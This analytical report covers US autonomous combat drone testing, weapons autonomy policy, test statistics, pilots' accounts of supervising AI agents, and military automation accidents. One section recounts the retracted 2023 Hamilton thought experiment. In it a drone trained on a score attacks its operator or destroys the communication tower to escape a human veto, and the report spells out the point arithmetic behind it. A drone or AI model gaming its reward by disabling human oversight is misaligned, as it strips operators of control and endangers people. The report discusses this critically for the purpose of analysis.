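The two CCA prototypes began flying in the second half of 2025, General Atomics' YFQ-42A first. Anduril chose to make its first flight semi-autonomous, which delayed it. *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests* (Losey, 2025) quotes the company's Jason Levin as saying there is "no operator with a stick and throttle" behind the scenes. A YFQ-42A has since crashed.

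In February 2026 the testers flew a YFQ-44A with two autonomy programs, Hivemind and Lattice, in one sortie. Basic flight software took the jet to the test area, where Hivemind flew a series of test cards, which are written lists of manoeuvres. Lattice, Anduril's own mission software, then took over and flew the same cards. Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) claims success on every test point. An Anduril engineer told the San Diego conference that the flight validated the government's common software standards.

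This design holds the airframe, airspace and orders constant, so any difference in behaviour comes from the software, apart from small effects such as wind. Comparing the two flight paths would show how much an outside observer could infer about a CCA's behaviour from its shape, which matters for escalation. Neither company nor the Air Force has published such a comparison.

The first EOU exercise with a CCA to get much publicity took place at Edwards and ended in April. The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes a series of YFQ-44A sorties that EOU members ran from start to finish, working with the 412th Test Wing, to learn how to deploy and sustain the aircraft when an enemy threatens its bases. The service said it had refined its procedures but gave no figures. Anduril's engineer said of an EOU exercise in a simulated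 austere setting, which may be the same one, that the company trained maintainers and operators within a week and that a single maintainer later got the aircraft ready for its next sortie.

The U.S. Air Force held its live missile shot in July only after two stages of preparation. Testers first had the YFQ-44A carry inert weapons to see how it handled, then checked in simulation that an operator's commands reached the weapon and that the aircraft carried them out precisely. This sequence is a sensible way to test the link between an operator and a missile, but it shows little about whether the operator has a correct picture of the target.

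Later that month the Air Force announced a multi-day exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. EOU crews serviced and refuelled YFQ-44As, armed them with inert AIM-120s, relaunched them and flew them near crewed aircraft. According to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026), staff from the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, which evaluates whether new weapons are fit for use, watched and collected data. Dutch air force personnel also attended. AIN's *U.S. Air Force Extends Collaborative Combat Aircraft Trials* adds that the service claimed to have demonstrated "reliability and extended range". The service gave no failure rate or distance, and it didn't describe the simulated scenarios included in the exercise.

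In October the Air Force moved control of a prototype to a crewed aircraft. An F-22 pilot sent broad instructions to one YFQ-44A, whose software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* lists the 412th Test Wing and the EOU among six organisations that took part. The test was reported as successful, and the Air Force plans to use the data to guide further software integration and testing.

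The flight that Stassis reported in November took place on 26 October. Several CCAs flew in formation under Hivemind and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time* notes that Shield AI disclosed neither the number nor the type of aircraft. The company expects the Air Force eventually to fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. Such updates would help engineers correct bad behaviour quickly, but the aircraft would then fly with slightly different software from the version tested the day before.

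The largest test has barely started. Trevithick and Altman (2026) reported on 3 December, in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, that CCAs had left Creech for Emerald Flag, an exercise that the 96th Test Wing at Eglin has led since 2020. Flight trackers followed two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s for about 1,785 miles to Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida. No results were available yet. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the EOU's director of operations, had said in September that the exercise would be the first in which CCAs joined older and newer crewed fighters in a combined attack on an enemy's air power. He hoped that pilots would start to trust the aircraft, which he considered as valuable as finding out whether the radio works.

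Earlier in the year, before Emerald Flag, Australia's MQ-28 took part in another large exercise, Valiant Shield 26 in the Pacific, with the EOU involved. Janes reported that the Air Force had scheduled the MQ-28 for both defensive and offensive missions against other aircraft. The MQ-28 is a similar type of aircraft but is not part of the US CCA programme.

### What the tests are for, and what they leave out

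The published aims of these tests don't mention escalation or an opponent's autonomous aircraft. The testers want to know whether the software runs on the jet, whether pilots can direct it without losing track of their own fight, and whether a small team can keep it flying from a remote base. These are reasonable things to establish first. As far as public accounts describe them, the opponents in the tests were much simpler than a rival air force's jet.

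| Test | Main published aim | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| XQ-58 intercepts, Eglin | Develop agents, then measure pilot workload | Not described |
| BQM-177A flight, December 2025 | Teaming between crewed and uncrewed aircraft | Two simulated aircraft |
| YFQ-44A at Edwards, April 2026 | Operating and supply procedures | None mentioned |
| YFQ-44A missile shot, July 2026 | Weapon employment | A digital target |
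| YFQ-44A at Creech, July 2026 | Dispersed operations | Simulated scenarios, not described |
| F-22 directing a YFQ-44A, October 2026 | Control from another aircraft | Simulated combat tasks, not described |
| CCA formation, October 2026 | Group flying and long-range tactics | Not described |
| Emerald Flag, December 2026 | Fighting alongside crewed aircraft | Not disclosed beforehand |

The closest exception is an earlier BQM-177A flight in August 2025. Janes reported that one of the Navy's aims was to show how AI could improve "threat representations", meaning how well a target drone imitates an enemy weapon. A target that reacts gives better practice than one on a fixed course. But the BQM-177A normally imitates a subsonic anti-ship cruise missile, so even this aim has more to do with shooting down a missile that reacts than with a tense patrol.

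Classified tests may cover more than the public record shows. The Air Force has reason to hide how its aircraft respond to a Chinese jet, and one of the leaders of Virtual Black Flag said there was little they could discuss in unclassified settings. It is therefore impossible to tell from public sources whether anyone has tested for escalation. In public, the Air Force hasn't presented escalation as something the CCA must be tested for, though it regularly presents human control of weapons that way.

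An escalation test would need different scoring from an ordinary intercept trial, in which the aircraft does well if it gets into a good firing position while avoiding the opponent's missiles. Testers could fly the same trial but also record the closest distance, the closing speed and how long the jet pointed its nose or radar at the other aircraft. They could then ask experienced pilots, without telling them which jets had crews, which approaches they would interpret as an attack. They could also let the opponent respond and check whether the two aircraft de-escalate or keep escalating. None of this requires a new aircraft, and much of it could be done in a simulator, but choosing the opponent's software would be hard.

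### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's rules go further than the published test aims. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so its testing requirements apply to a CCA even while a person approves every shot. Developers must verify the hardware and software and show that the weapon performs reliably "under realistic conditions", including against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. If developers later change the software, they must test again to check that the change hasn't weakened the weapon's safety features.

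To limit unintended engagements, the directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time, area and other limits the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from its operator. These rules suit a missile that may lose its target and find another, but they don't cover a jet that alarms a foreign crew without firing.

The directive sets no numerical limit on unintended engagements. It requires "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as intended, and officials decide how much is sufficient. The Arms Control Association pointed out that the 2023 text seems stricter because it adds the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, but that it also helps developers get autonomous weapons built by clarifying what they must do to win approval. Both readings are fair, because a clear procedure makes careless approval harder even though it makes approval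 easier in general.

Under a US directive, under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve some autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Breaking Defense reported when the directive came out that the deputy secretary can waive either review or both "in cases of urgent military need". A crisis over a disputed sea could plausibly qualify, and a waiver would then remove the extra check when a mistake would do the most damage.

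Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review if they have no mode in which they function as autonomous weapons. A CCA that can fire only at a target chosen by a person would be exempt, but one with a dormant mode for choosing its own targets would not. The directive also exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles by automatically engaging objects rather than people. On a plain reading, this could cover an uncrewed jet that shoots at an approaching uncrewed jet while a person watches. The Air Force's stricter rule for CCAs forbids this today, but the directive would allow the service to relax that rule without senior review.

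Scharre (2023) called the January 2023 directive the first major update of the policy since 2012. Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The revision was due by 3 September. It isn't publicly known whether the Pentagon met that deadline, and the January 2023 version is still the latest available.

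New guidance on how US forces choose targets, which the Pentagon approved in April 2026 and Bloomberg reviewed, gives a hint of where a revision might go. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the guidance foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous ones. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, which is compatible with the guidance because the official was describing current practice. The change would matter greatly for testing, because every successful trial in which an agent had to ask permission is evidence about the agent and operator working together. The same agent might do much worse if the operator only watched.

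### The draft manuals

The person controlling a CCA needs more practical guidance than a Pentagon-wide directive provides. Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of operating manuals for CCAs, and Air Force headquarters is changing its general flying publications to cover them. Search, who has read the drafts, is the main public source for both facts.

The text of the drafts isn't public. The Air Force usually publishes three volumes for each type of aircraft, on training crews, evaluating them and operating the aircraft. If the CCA drafts follow this pattern, the third volume is the most relevant, because it would normally contain procedures for lost links and other abnormal situations. It might also specify how close a CCA may fly to a foreign aircraft, or who decides to turn it away.

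Search writes that no existing guidance teaches operators to judge whether an agent that surprises them is "smart or broken", and he proposes a separate manual for supervising agents on any airframe. His criticism is credible because it draws on his own test flights, but he is also arguing for his own proposal, and the drafts may have changed since he read them.

The manuals also depend on test results that have not yet been published. A rule such as "keep at least ten kilometres from a foreign jet" is useful only if somebody has measured how well the software obeys it, including when the foreign jet approaches. Search proposes using simulators to map how reliable an agent is at each task, so that operators can work with probabilities instead of instinct. The map's usefulness would depend on how many trials were run and which opponents the agent faced.

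### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose that a team stages *n* encounters and sees no unintended engagement. Suppose also that every encounter has the same unknown probability *p* of producing one, and that no encounter affects another. The chance of a completely clean record is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were high, a clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. The usual convention is to ask how high *p* could be before the chance of that luck fell to 5%:

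(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95% upper bound on the rate, is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

After 300 trials with no unintended engagements, the upper bound on the rate of such engagements is 1% per encounter. At that rate, 2,000 real encounters would produce 20 unintended engagements on average. A fleet of 500 aircraft would reach 2,000 encounters once each aircraft had met a foreign one four times.

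| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the rate | Expected events in 2,000 encounters at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.2 |

The true rate could be far below the bound, or even zero. But 300 clean trials aren't enough to distinguish a jet that never makes this mistake from one that makes it once in 150 encounters on average, because the second jet would still get through all 300 without a mistake about 13% of the time. A single failure would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

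Live flying can't easily provide the larger numbers. At ten staged encounters a week, 300 would take about seven months and 3,000 nearly six years. The Air Force hasn't published how many encounters its CCAs have flown, but the 2026 exercises suggest it is still learning to fly them in small groups. Any claim about very rare events will have to rest mostly on simulation.

Simulated trials are easy to run in large numbers, but they are often less independent than they look. Suppose a team runs ten scenarios 30 times each, changing only small details such as the wind. If the agent's behaviour depends almost entirely on the scenario, the 300 runs provide little more evidence than ten. With no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 26% for ten independent trials, compared with about 1% for 300.

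Software updates cause a similar problem. Strictly speaking, a trial is evidence only about the software version that flew it. Engineers can argue that an update to the radio doesn't affect how the jet turns, and they will often be right. But Search warns that even an agent with "ten thousand years of perfect training data" would go wrong if the latest update contained a bug. If the Air Force gets the overnight updates that Shield AI expects, it will have to rerun large sets of simulated trials every night or rely on its engineers' judgment about which old results still hold.

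The count also depends on what the team records as a failure. If it records only unintended engagements, a trial in which the agent makes a provocative turn but nobody fires counts as clean. The 3/*n* bound could therefore be correct for unintended engagements and still not apply to how often the aircraft provokes somebody.

More trials don't help at all if the real opponent behaves unlike the simulated one. The bound applies to encounters drawn from the same mix as the tests. Suppose that in a fraction *q* of real encounters the opponent does something that the simulator never included, and that the rate of unintended engagements in those encounters is *r*. The overall rate is then

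(1 − *q*) × *p* + *q* × *r*

The tests limit *p* but not *r*, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If *q* is 10% and the 300 trials hold *p* to 1%, the overall rate could be as high as 10.9%, or 218 events in 2,000 encounters. A million clean trials would bring *p* close to zero, but the worst case would still be 10%. These are the highest rates the tests can't rule out, not forecasts. An agent may cope perfectly well with behaviour it has never met, but the testers would have no data to show that it does.

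*q* can also change, because a rival who learns how an American jet responds can choose to fly in ways that its testers never tried, perhaps to embarrass the United States or to draw the first shot. The directive mentions adaptive adversaries, but a test team still has to think up the ways a rival might adapt.

Test teams can narrow the gap by varying the opponent as much as possible. They could use several companies' software, human pilots in simulators, and programs that search for opponent behaviour that makes the jet under test fail. Such a search can find in an afternoon a fault that random trials would miss for years. But testers can't use it to estimate how often the jet would fail against a real rival, because nobody knows how often that rival would fly in the way that triggers the fault.

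## What do the people who fly and supervise these aircraft report?

Few people have commanded an aircraft that picks its own turns, and most who discuss it publicly talk about trust and workload. Search, the test pilot, is more specific. He wrote in September 2026 that his greatest challenge in testing came when "in a single keystroke" he stopped being the pilot and became "something like a dog handler", supervising an agent instead of steering an aircraft. He also describes a mistake the agent made, which officials rarely do.

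### The turn that Search stopped

The agent had the simple task of holding an altitude and an airspeed inside an area marked on a map, and working out which way to turn to stay there. According to Search, this was the first live flight on one of these aircraft to use the autonomy core, the software foundation that all versions share. His job was to take over if necessary, and the team kept an expert on call.

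The aircraft made what he calls an "inappropriate turn". He ordered it onto a heading the team had planned beforehand, which made it less likely to turn somewhere unexpected and hit another aircraft.

Search doesn't conclude that operators should always do what he did, because he says an agent's behaviour can be "both correct and unexpected". Aircrews have traditionally treated a surprise as a malfunction or fallen back on a ranked list of limits. That suits rule-based software, but an operator who stops an agent every time it does something surprising will also block some good decisions.

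His own flight supports only half of that claim, because the unexpected turn was wrong and he was right to end it. In his other example, which is hypothetical, one corner of a patrol area closes. A human pilot would adjust the route slightly, but an agent might cut across the corner to cover more ground. That could be an improvement or a violation, depending on why the corner closed. There may well be flights in which an agent surprised its supervisor and was right, but Search doesn't describe one.

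### A manual for supervising agents

Search rejects three alternatives to the separate manual he proposes for supervising agents. Senior leaders could dictate how units use the aircraft, but he thinks the people who use them in combat should decide what is valuable. Each aircraft's manual could include an instruction to "expect the unexpected", but that is too vague to help. The Pentagon could amend Directive 3000.09, but he thinks the directive is the wrong place for such detail. The Air Force already has manuals for flight testing and for evacuating patients that apply across aircraft types, and he would model the new manual on them.

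The manual would rate tasks by how hard they are for the agent, which may have little to do with how hard they are for a person. A pilot with 20 years of close air support in an F-16 might struggle to switch to stealth missions in a B-2. But an agent trained on close air support in a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to close air support in an area of a different shape. So the ratings would cover small tasks, such as staying inside a boundary or timing a weapon release.

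An invented example shows why Search also wants the manual to state reliability as probabilities. Suppose an agent makes the right boundary turn 99.9% of the time in a rectangular area and 97% of the time in an irregular one. If a patrol needs 12 such turns and each is independent, the agent completes about 99% of the rectangular patrols without a wrong turn, but only about 69% of the irregular ones. Search admits that working out real figures won't be easy, partly because sensor data may be worse in combat than in training.

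The last factor is the operator's attention. People often ask Search how many drones he can fly at once. The answer is one if he is landing it with a joystick, but "potentially hundreds" if he is managing patrols in fixed areas. A fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy might have time for one command every five minutes. The manual would therefore rate a task as more difficult when the agent needs more commands than its operator has time to send.

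### A surprise seen from the other side

Search asks operators to judge surprises on their merits. The operator knows the task and can cancel the manoeuvre, but a foreign pilot or radar crew can only guess the intent behind it. Search doesn't discuss foreign observers, so the point about them is an inference from his argument, and no pilot has reported it.

Suppose that an agent makes a surprising manoeuvre, which is a mistake with probability *p*. If the manoeuvre is good, letting it continue gains *G*. If it is a mistake, letting it continue costs *C*. With no foreign aircraft nearby, the operator should let it continue if

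(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *C*

If *G* is 1 and *C* is 9, this means tolerating surprises as long as fewer than 10% of them are mistakes. Now add a foreign crew that takes the manoeuvre for an attack with probability *m*, at a cost of *E*. The condition becomes

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *C* + *m* × *E*

Let *E* be 100, since a clash is far worse than a spoiled patrol. If the foreign crew misreads one manoeuvre in 200, the operator should tolerate surprises only while fewer than 5% are mistakes. If it misreads one in 50, the operator should stop every surprise, even from an agent that never makes a mistake. These numbers are invented, and an abrupt correction may also alarm the foreign crew. But the formula shows that better software lowers *p* but not *m*. To lower *m*, the aircraft has to behave in ways that foreign crews recognise.

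In wartime the answer could be the opposite. The enemy already assumes that the aircraft is hostile, so *E* is small, and confusing the enemy is an advantage. Search mentions that an autonomous wingman might save a pilot's life by distracting an opponent. A manual organised by mission could permit little surprising behaviour on a peacetime patrol and much more in combat. The peacetime rule would give up some of what the Air Force is paying for. Search thinks that a service unwilling to give agents this latitude should buy more remote-controlled drones or missiles instead.

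His point about attention also matters more when a foreign aircraft is present. If the busy fighter pilot sends a command exactly every five minutes, a two-minute encounter that begins at a random moment has a 60% chance of starting and ending between two commands. An alarm could prompt the pilot to look sooner. Someone supervising 200 patrols would need over half an hour to spend ten seconds on each, so the alarm would have to identify the right patrol, and the agent would have to recognise that its own manoeuvre looks threatening.

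### What other officers mean by trust

Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the Experimental Operations Unit, said in February 2026 that he treats the software much like a student pilot. It has to show that it can stay in its airspace and avoid other aircraft before it gets harder tasks. The goal is an agent as good as a highly proficient fighter pilot. Jensen was speaking at a symposium of the Air & Space Forces Association, which supports the service, and his remarks appear in the association's transcript, *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026).

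Jensen said trust develops when the software does what you expected "and you see that over and over again". This is nearly the opposite of Search's advice. If trust comes from meeting expectations, even a good surprise reduces it. Jensen hopes one day to tell the software company after a flight that he didn't like what the agent did, and to have a fix the next morning. Search would first want to know whether the agent had made a mistake. The two views may suit different stages, since an instructor expects a student to fly predictably before improvising. Jensen's standard is safer for an encounter with a foreign jet, provided the foreign crew has similar expectations.

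They also seem to disagree about manuals. When someone asked whether operators would need a guidebook for the tablet that sends commands to the aircraft, Jensen's team asked in reply whether people have a manual for their smartphone. But operators can find the tablet easy to use and still not know whether the turn it displays is sensible. Search's manual is meant to teach that judgment.

Colonel Timothy Helfrich, the acquisition official on the same panel, said pilots' preferences changed during simulator trials of the cockpit display. At first they wanted to see everything and control every detail. After watching the software work hundreds of times, they asked for less information and gave the software broad instructions, like plays in American football. Jensen said managing the other aircraft still places quite a high burden on a pilot, so removing clutter makes sense. The risk is that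 pilots learn what they can ignore from simulated flights that go well, and may then lack information they need when they encounter a foreign aircraft. Crews of Patriot missile batteries had also come to rely on automation before the accidents of 2003.

Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, wants people to be able to judge the software's inputs and outputs "intuitively". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* interprets this to mean that pilots won't trust an agent whose decisions they can't understand. Search prefers measured probabilities to intuition. Pilots could use both, but an operator with 30 seconds to decide will probably rely on intuition, so training would have to use the measurements to shape that intuition.

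### Asking an agent why it turned

Jensen and Major Trent McMullen, the F-15 pilot whose squadron tests learned agents at Eglin, both worry about debriefing. After a sortie, pilots ask each other why they did something and keep asking until they find the mistake in perception, decision or execution. Jensen said that in early demonstrations of the autonomy software, engineers had to search through code to find out why it had done something, which took too long for a pilots' debrief. His unit is working on the problem with MIT Lincoln Laboratory, among others. At the San Diego conference, according to Aerospace America, McMullen argued that trust will depend on being able to question agents in this way, and the panel acknowledged that this is difficult with "black-box" models.

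Jensen would like to ask a large language model what the agent did and why. The answer would be one program's explanation of another's behavior, and someone would have to check it against the flight data, because a plausible explanation could be wrong without anyone noticing.

Neither officer connects debriefing with escalation. But a government whose jet has just alarmed or hit a foreign aircraft needs to learn quickly whether the jet's software made a mistake, and a good debriefing tool could show whether it did. If the jet were lost at sea, investigators would have only the data it had transmitted. They might also have many operators to interview. Jensen expects "potentially dozens of different people" to interact with one aircraft during a day, as control passes between ground stations and cockpits. The person in charge when the jet turned towards the foreign aircraft may have taken over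 only minutes earlier.

The San Diego panel also raised the possibility that an enemy could spoof communications by sending false messages that look genuine. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Borger of Air Combat Command said that software can identify threats and recommend attacks, but operators confirm whether a target is hostile. Both remarks are relevant to escalation, but the panel discussed them as questions of security and human control.

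### Robot fighters on both sides

Then-Major General Christopher Niemi told the Senate Armed Services Committee's airland subcommittee on 12 May 2026 that CCAs would be one of the Air Force's main ways to explore practical uses of AI. He said he had no doubt the service would find "some disappointments and nasty surprises" along with opportunities. Aerospace America quotes him as predicting that a "robot fighter" will eventually be better than a crewed one, and as saying it would be a "tragic shame" if the United States had no better answer when facing such aircraft.

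Niemi imagines meeting an opponent's autonomous fighters, but he worries that the United States might lose to them. He didn't specify what the nasty surprises would be, and in context they could be anything from poor performance to dangerous behaviour. Counting the phrase as a warning about escalation would read too much into it.

The written statement for the same hearing, *Air Force, Force Structure and Modernization Programs* (Tabor, Cropsey and Niemi, 2026), calls the CCA and the F-47, a future crewed fighter, the top modernisation priority in the fighter fleet. Its passage on the two aircraft is about survivability, autonomy and having enough of them. Niemi mentions the nasty surprises only in spoken answers, so it is worth checking what witnesses say under questioning as well as what they submit.

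*US warns robot fighters may surpass human pilots* (2026), a report on the hearing by the Indian agency IANS in Lokmat Times, gives Niemi's prediction in the same words as Aerospace America. But it cuts off his "tragic shame" sentence before the relevant part, where he mentions facing better robot fighters, so he seems to be talking only about American technology. It also puts the hearing on a Wednesday, but the official DVIDS video (2026) is dated 12 May, a Tuesday.

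IANS also reports Niemi's forecast that CCAs will at first work "under the supervision of an F-22 pilot tethered". The October test in which an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A fits this forecast, but one test of one prototype is only early evidence of how squadrons will operate.

Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary under President Biden, has spoken most directly about these aircraft meeting each other. In July 2026 he said that China is working on the same capability and that air battles could soon be CCA against CCA (Defense News, 2026). He said that how well the United States understands Chinese systems and tactics will depend on intelligence, which he called a "hard game". Kendall was talking about how to win such a battle, but a poor understanding of Chinese systems and tactics could also help start one. He also said that in simulations, pilots with CCAs are beating those without them and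 losing no crewed fighters, but he gave no figures and didn't say how the simulated enemy behaved.

Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, is much gloomier. "Humanity is losing control, in my opinion, however subjective it may be," he told the Daily Telegraph in an interview summarised in TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty*. He has far more experience of drone warfare than the American officers, but with different machines and in a country already at war. His warning is about AI weapons in general and how they might affect civilisation, rather than how a first clash between two air forces might spread.

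Brovdi has also been wrong before. In September 2024 he told The Economist that Ukraine's drones would no longer need human pilots within six to eight months, which didn't happen. A Russian drone strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 may not support his fear either. Ukrainian investigators concluded that the drone had chosen its final target itself, but TechRadar also writes that a human operator had picked the target before the drone locked on. If so, the strike used the narrow form of autonomy already common in Ukraine.

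### The drone that never attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led the US Air Force's AI testing, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023) reports that he described a simulated test in which a drone had the task of destroying anti-aircraft missile sites and a person gave the final go or no-go. In this account, training had taught the drone that destroying the sites was the preferred result, so it attacked the operator who kept refusing permission. Willison (2023) reproduces the passage and adds a later correction.

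In the second part of the story, as Gizmodo Australia quotes Hamilton, the drone would lose points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to stop it.

Suppose a drone earns ten points for each site it destroys, and its operator forbids attacks on four of the ten sites. An obedient drone scores 60. If killing the operator removes the veto, the drone has an incentive to do it, because its score rises to 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator would cut that to 50, making obedience the better choice, but destroying the tower would carry no penalty and still earn 100. Machine-learning researchers take this kind of problem seriously because software trained to raise a score can do so in ways its designers didn't want.

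But on 2 June an Air Force spokesperson said that the service had run no such simulation and that the story was a "hypothetical thought experiment", according to *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (Demarest, 2023). Hamilton told the Society that he "mis-spoke" and that the idea had come from outside the military. *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* (Daily Kos, 2023) reproduces the Society's correction, in which he adds that the Air Force wouldn't need to run the experiment "to realise that this is a plausible outcome".

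Hamilton was a senior officer in a relevant job and told the story at a professional conference, but his credentials did little to prevent the error. The details could have raised doubts earlier. For a drone to learn this behaviour, the simulator must include an operator and a tower that the drone can destroy, and destroying them must stop the veto from reaching it. The drone must also be able to fire unless it receives a veto. If it needs a "go" before each shot, as the original account suggests, destroying the tower would not help it. A reporter who asked what happened when the link failed, or which software flew the test, might have discovered the mistake before publishing.

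### Weighing the accounts

The Hamilton episode suggests four questions to ask of any such account: whether the witness saw the event or only heard about it, how closely the conditions resembled the ones that matter, what the witness's organisation stands to gain, and whether records from another source confirm it.

| Witness | Basis and conditions | Interest | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
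| Search | His own flights on a controlled test range | Wants the Air Force to adopt his manual | None published for the wrong turn |
| Jensen | Simulators and work alongside testers, then his unit's sorties | Has to make CCAs useful to combat units | Air Force announcements, without failure rates |
| McMullen | His squadron's tests with simulated shots | Responsible for the work he describes | No published success rates |
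| Niemi | Forecasts from a senior post | Was asking Congress for money | Video of his words, and one F-22 test |
| Kendall | A flight in an AI-modified F-16, and simulation results he cites | Led the service while it developed the programme | None published for the simulations |
| Brovdi | Command of drone forces in a war | Wants allies to build such forces faster | His 2024 forecast failed |

Helfrich told another panel at the symposium that he was "laser focused on putting lethal mass into the hands of the operators" (Air & Space Forces Association, *AI Autonomy in the Fight*). That is his job, and it doesn't make him wrong, but it makes his good news less informative than bad news from the same programme would be. Search's account of the wrong turn is more credible because a test pilot gains little by inventing a fault in an aircraft his own service is buying, although he does have a proposal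 to promote.

Jensen's later statements rest on more direct experience than his earlier ones. When he spoke in February 2026, Helfrich was still promising to give Jensen's unit CCAs within months. By April, the unit's own members were running the sorties. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*, Jensen says they were working at a "risk tolerance accepted by the USAF's most senior leaders", but he doesn't specify how much risk that was.

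Search and Helfrich may contradict each other. Helfrich told the February panel that both companies' mission autonomy software had "performed as expected" in flight, while Search reports an inappropriate turn on the autonomy core's first live flight. They may be describing different flights, since Search says he was a safety pilot in the autumn of 2025 and the Air Force announced the first CCA flight with mission autonomy software in February 2026. Or they may be judging the same flight by different standards, since software can complete its test points and still make one bad turn. The flight log and the list of test points would probably show which explanation is right, but the Air Force hasn't published either.

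Quotations from the February panel need checking, because the Association used AI to produce its transcript and asks readers to report errors. In the transcript, Jensen wants to talk to a language model "and it explain what the autonomy did". The magazine's version leaves out "it", so Jensen seems to want to do the explaining to the model himself.

None of these witnesses discusses how a surprising manoeuvre might escalate an encounter with a foreign aircraft. This is weak evidence about whether they worry about it, because they were mostly asked about other subjects. At the February panel the moderator, Heather Penney of the Mitchell Institute, asked about testing, training, software updates and where to base the aircraft. She didn't ask what an agent does when a foreign jet turns towards it, or who had chosen that response.

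## What do accidents with automated weapons and aircraft show?

Search's wrong turn is hard to check because the Air Force hasn't published the flight log. After a crash or a friendly-fire shooting, investigators get the logs, interview the people involved and usually publish part of what they find. Their reports explain in detail how people and automated systems together cause a mistaken shot. The reports are weaker evidence about escalation, because in most of these cases the people who fired and the people they hit were on the same side.

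### How an accident board works

The US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on the loss of engine power in a remotely piloted MQ-9A is a good example of the method. The engine failed on 31 August 2025 in US Central Command's area, which is mainly the Middle East. Air Combat Command appointed Colonel Brian Desautels to lead a board that also included a lawyer, an MQ-9 pilot, a maintenance specialist and a recorder. Desautels signed the report on 6 August 2026.

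The board reconstructed the events from the aircraft's data and the crew's testimony. After nearly 19 hours of normal flight, the fuel flow jumped from 163 to 280 pounds an hour and the engine lost all torque. The aircraft automatically tried to restart the engine after five seconds and again after almost six minutes. The crew tried twice more, then glided the aircraft to a forced landing in open country.

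The board also checked other explanations, such as the weather and the crew's health, and found no evidence for them. US forces had destroyed the wreckage, so the recorded data mattered a great deal. General Atomics, which makes the MQ-9, reproduced the odd jump in fuel flow in its laboratory by suddenly closing a shutoff valve. Desautels concluded that worn wiring inside the fuel control unit had closed the valve in flight. He only had to find this more likely than not, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence.

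A board separates the cause from contributing factors, which make an accident more likely or more serious but wouldn't cause it alone. This board listed three human factors as relevant: automation that created a hazard, inadequate planning or briefing, and unclear guidance. It didn't explain how each applied, and elsewhere it found no evidence that planning played a part. It may have meant that nobody told the crew about an engine change three days earlier, and that the rules didn't require a test flight after such a change. The distinction matters for prevention because better wiring would stop this failure from recurring, while a test flight might also catch faults nobody has thought of.

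### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground. An operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode, but only on the loop in automatic mode. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot over more than 35 years, led the Army's effort to make its operators more vigilant after the accidents. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where misidentifying something is much easier.

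In the first accident, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article about software in military accidents, dates it to 23 March, while CNAS gives 24 March. The Patriot's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which friendly aircraft use to identify themselves to friendly radars, should have exposed the mistake but didn't work. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. According to Scharre's CNAS report, the battery was in a semi-autonomous mode and the operator approved the shot, so the operator could have prevented the accident by refusing.

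After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army cut the training of Patriot crews and staffed them with less experienced people. An Army investigation later criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". Researchers call such uncritical trust in what a machine reports *automation bias*. Hawley concludes from this that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever the rules require.

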